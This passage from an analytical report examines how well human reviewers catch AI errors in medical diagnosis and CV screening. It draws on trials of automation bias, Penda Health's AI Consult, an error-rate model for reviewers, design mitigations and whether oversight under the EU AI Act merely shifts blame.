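The participants were online and filling imaginary jobs, and the candidates were about equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a clearly worse candidate. A professional recruiter might resist more if the recommended person was visibly weaker. But bias is hardest to catch when candidates are equally good, because every shortlist looks reasonable by itself and the pattern appears only when someone counts the results across many vacancies. The CV ranker therefore needs to show selection rates as well as CVs.

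### Following wrong advice in medicine

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

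Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The average covers all six cases, including the three in which the advice was unaltered. If the harm was confined to the altered cases, the drop in those was about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Everyone had also taken the course, so it may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

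*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Wrong AI advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline, while correct advice greatly improved it.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A product that was wrong this often might soon lose its users' trust, so the figures are better evidence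 of how people react to a wrong suggestion than of how many patients a real tool would harm.

Some evidence suggests that human oversight can catch a model's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of the model's responses. When cardiologists oversaw the model, they usually identified such content, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of the inventions were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex, and the cardiologists were working in their own specialty.

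*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in a real clinic were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had used it from those of doctors who hadn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying much, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious error.

### When the software checks the clinician

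At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician decides first, and a tool called AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, checks the electronic notes for mistakes in the background. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark offers advice the clinician can choose to open, and a red alert appears when the clinician must acknowledge the warning before continuing. The clinician always makes the final decision.

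*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly assigned 57 clinicians to have access to the tool and 49 to work without it. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which group they came from.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance.

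OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The raters also saw only the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more complete notes can make care look better than it was.

A later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure, which occurred within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial could have missed a small benefit.

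Independent experts again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes. Individual patients may well have benefited too. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician, Njeri, would have sent a child home if not for the tool's warning. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

The trial also found that clinicians often failed to act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. So a provider has to worry about overseers rejecting correct outputs as well as accepting wrong ones.

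*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason for caution about ratings based on notes. At two clinics in Nigeria, 21 health workers saw 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each, which they could revise after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic also examined and treated each patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

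The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback had improved care in 95% of cases. Academic doctors who read a selected sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw almost no improvement. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38.3%. Diagnoses did not improve, and the number of useless tests rose.

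The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. On tests and prescriptions, its recommendations were about as likely to move the plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. They had been trained to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with, which is roughly the role Article 14 sets out for an overseer.

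### How much a reviewer changes the error rate

Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases. A reviewer catches and corrects half of those errors, but also wrongly overturns 3% of the correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs:

- 100 are wrong, and the reviewer misses 50 of them;
- 900 are correct, and the reviewer turns 27 of them into errors;
- 77 errors remain, so the final error rate is 7.7%.

The reviewer catches half the errors but reduces the total by less than a quarter. If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct outputs they overturn, then:

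final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The same reviewer can make a better model worse:

| Model's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 3.9% |

With these catch and override rates, review stops helping once the model's error rate falls below about 5.7%. A company that switches to a more accurate model therefore can't assume its old review procedure still reduces errors.

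This treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose the model misses 20 emergencies in 1,000 cases, and the reviewer catches ten of them but sends about 29 other patients to hospital unnecessarily. If a missed emergency is seven times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio in Cortico's benchmark, the review is well worth having even though it roughly doubles the number of errors.

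A provider must measure the final error rate of the person and the system together, with the real interface and the kind of people who will use it. Neither the model's accuracy nor the share of outputs that reviewers change can replace this measurement. In the first example, the reviewer changes 77 outputs, 50 rightly and 27 wrongly. If the reviewer instead changed 77 correct outputs and missed every error, the share of outputs changed would be the same, but the final error rate would be 17.7%.

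The provider also needs to know the catch rate and the wrong-override rate separately, to know what to fix. About 100 wrong outputs are enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. Planting known errors in a test is much quicker than collecting them from ordinary use, because at a 10% error rate it would take about 1,000 cases to find 100 errors, and someone would have to work out which outputs were wrong.

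A provider should compare how well people perform using the model with how well the model and people each perform alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well by itself. A provider that tested only the model would have expected a much better result.

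For a CV ranker, the provider has to create test cases with a clear answer, for example by putting an obviously well-qualified applicant near the bottom of the list and checking whether the recruiter finds them. If recruiters open only the top 20 of 600 CVs, they will catch none of the applicants wrongly rejected below the cut-off, however carefully they read those 20.

### Designs that may help

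One form of oversight has people make their own decision before they see the model's advice. Penda's clinicians and the Nigerian health workers both did this, with very different results. Neither experiment compared this order with showing the advice first, so we can't tell from them how much the order matters. Deciding first does leave a record of what the person thought, so we can count how often the advice changed a right answer into a wrong one. A recruiter who had to judge all 600 CVs first would gain nothing from the ranker, but could rate a random 30 without seeing their scores and then compare the ratings with the scores.

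Explanations are a popular remedy for automation bias, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce it and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The review also reports that people defer more to the machine when its output is harder to check. This suggests putting evidence the reviewer can verify in seconds next to the output, such as the line in the CV that mentions a qualification or the laboratory result behind a diagnosis, instead of a fluent paragraph of reasons that the reviewer has to take on trust.

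The most direct evidence concerns warnings about doubtful answers. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models.

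The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be quite small. The trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the benchmark figure and how much from the traffic lights. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, whereas a real product would depend on the other models not sharing its mistakes. Still, a provider could add this feature without retraining anything.

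Wilson and colleagues planted an unqualified candidate partly to check whether participants were paying attention. Participants chose him in 345 of 2,300 scenarios (15%), even though the AI never recommended him. After the researchers removed those scenarios, participants in the remaining ones still followed the biased advice. A planted case therefore has to resemble the error the provider is worried about, because an obviously unqualified candidate exposes reviewers who aren't reading but not those who read carefully and still copy a biased ranking.

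None of these experiments tested whether planting errors during normal use keeps reviewers alert. This seems worth trying, particularly because the mammogram experiment used a run of correct suggestions to build trust. A hospital would have to plant the errors in old cases, because a false recommendation about a current patient could affect that patient's care.

*Limits on workload.* Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute per qualified CV, to imitate real screening, but didn't test whether more time helped people resist bias. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice. A recruiter with hundreds of applications probably needs more time, but there is no good evidence here that more time is enough.

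Penda found in testing that clinicians might start to ignore alerts if the tool raised too many, so Penda kept red alerts for serious problems. It also had to make the tool faster, because late advice reached clinicians after they had told the patient what would happen next.

*Coaching and follow-up.* During the first month at Penda, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches, showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, and kept improving the software, and the rate fell to about 20%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%. Penda made these changes together, so it isn't clear which of them worked. The later randomised trial had no added incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why clinicians ignored so many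 valid alerts.

Some participants in Wilson and colleagues' study took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between race and status, before screening the CVs. Choices that went against the usual stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. An employer shouldn't rely on the test to correct a biased ranker.

Whichever design it chooses, the provider should make errors easy to report. The Nigerian health workers reported a model error in only 0.5% of visits, yet 56% of them said afterwards that the model had made errors. The researchers suspect that workers left errors unreported because they had to write an explanation each time. A provider that relied on those reports for its monitoring would conclude that its model rarely made errors.

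### Whether oversight just shifts the blame

Critics object that a human reviewer gives everyone else someone to blame. A vendor can sell a biased ranking tool, an employer can allow only a minute per CV, and both can blame the recruiter who approved the shortlist. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary by researchers behind the CV experiment, argues that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short because people can't adequately identify and correct the bias. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker named Walter complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

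Under the Act, the provider and the deployer keep their own duties even when a recruiter reviews the results, and they face the fines, not the recruiter. Article 14 particularly covers risks that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements. A provider therefore can't skip its bias tests just because a recruiter will check the results, and adding a reviewer doesn't take the product out of the high-risk class.

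This answers the vendor's excuse well, but it doesn't fully protect the reviewer. An employer can still discipline a recruiter, and a patient may still be able to sue a doctor under national law. A doctor who goes against the software's advice may also have to justify that decision if the patient does badly, so following the advice is safer for the doctor.

Removing the human reviewer would make things worse in many cases, because a doctor can notice things about a patient that aren't in the notes, and someone has to be able to stop a failing system. But a provider that cites human review as a safeguard should publish the error rates with and without it in the instructions for deployers. If the two rates are the same, the review makes the doctor responsible for the software's mistakes without reducing them.
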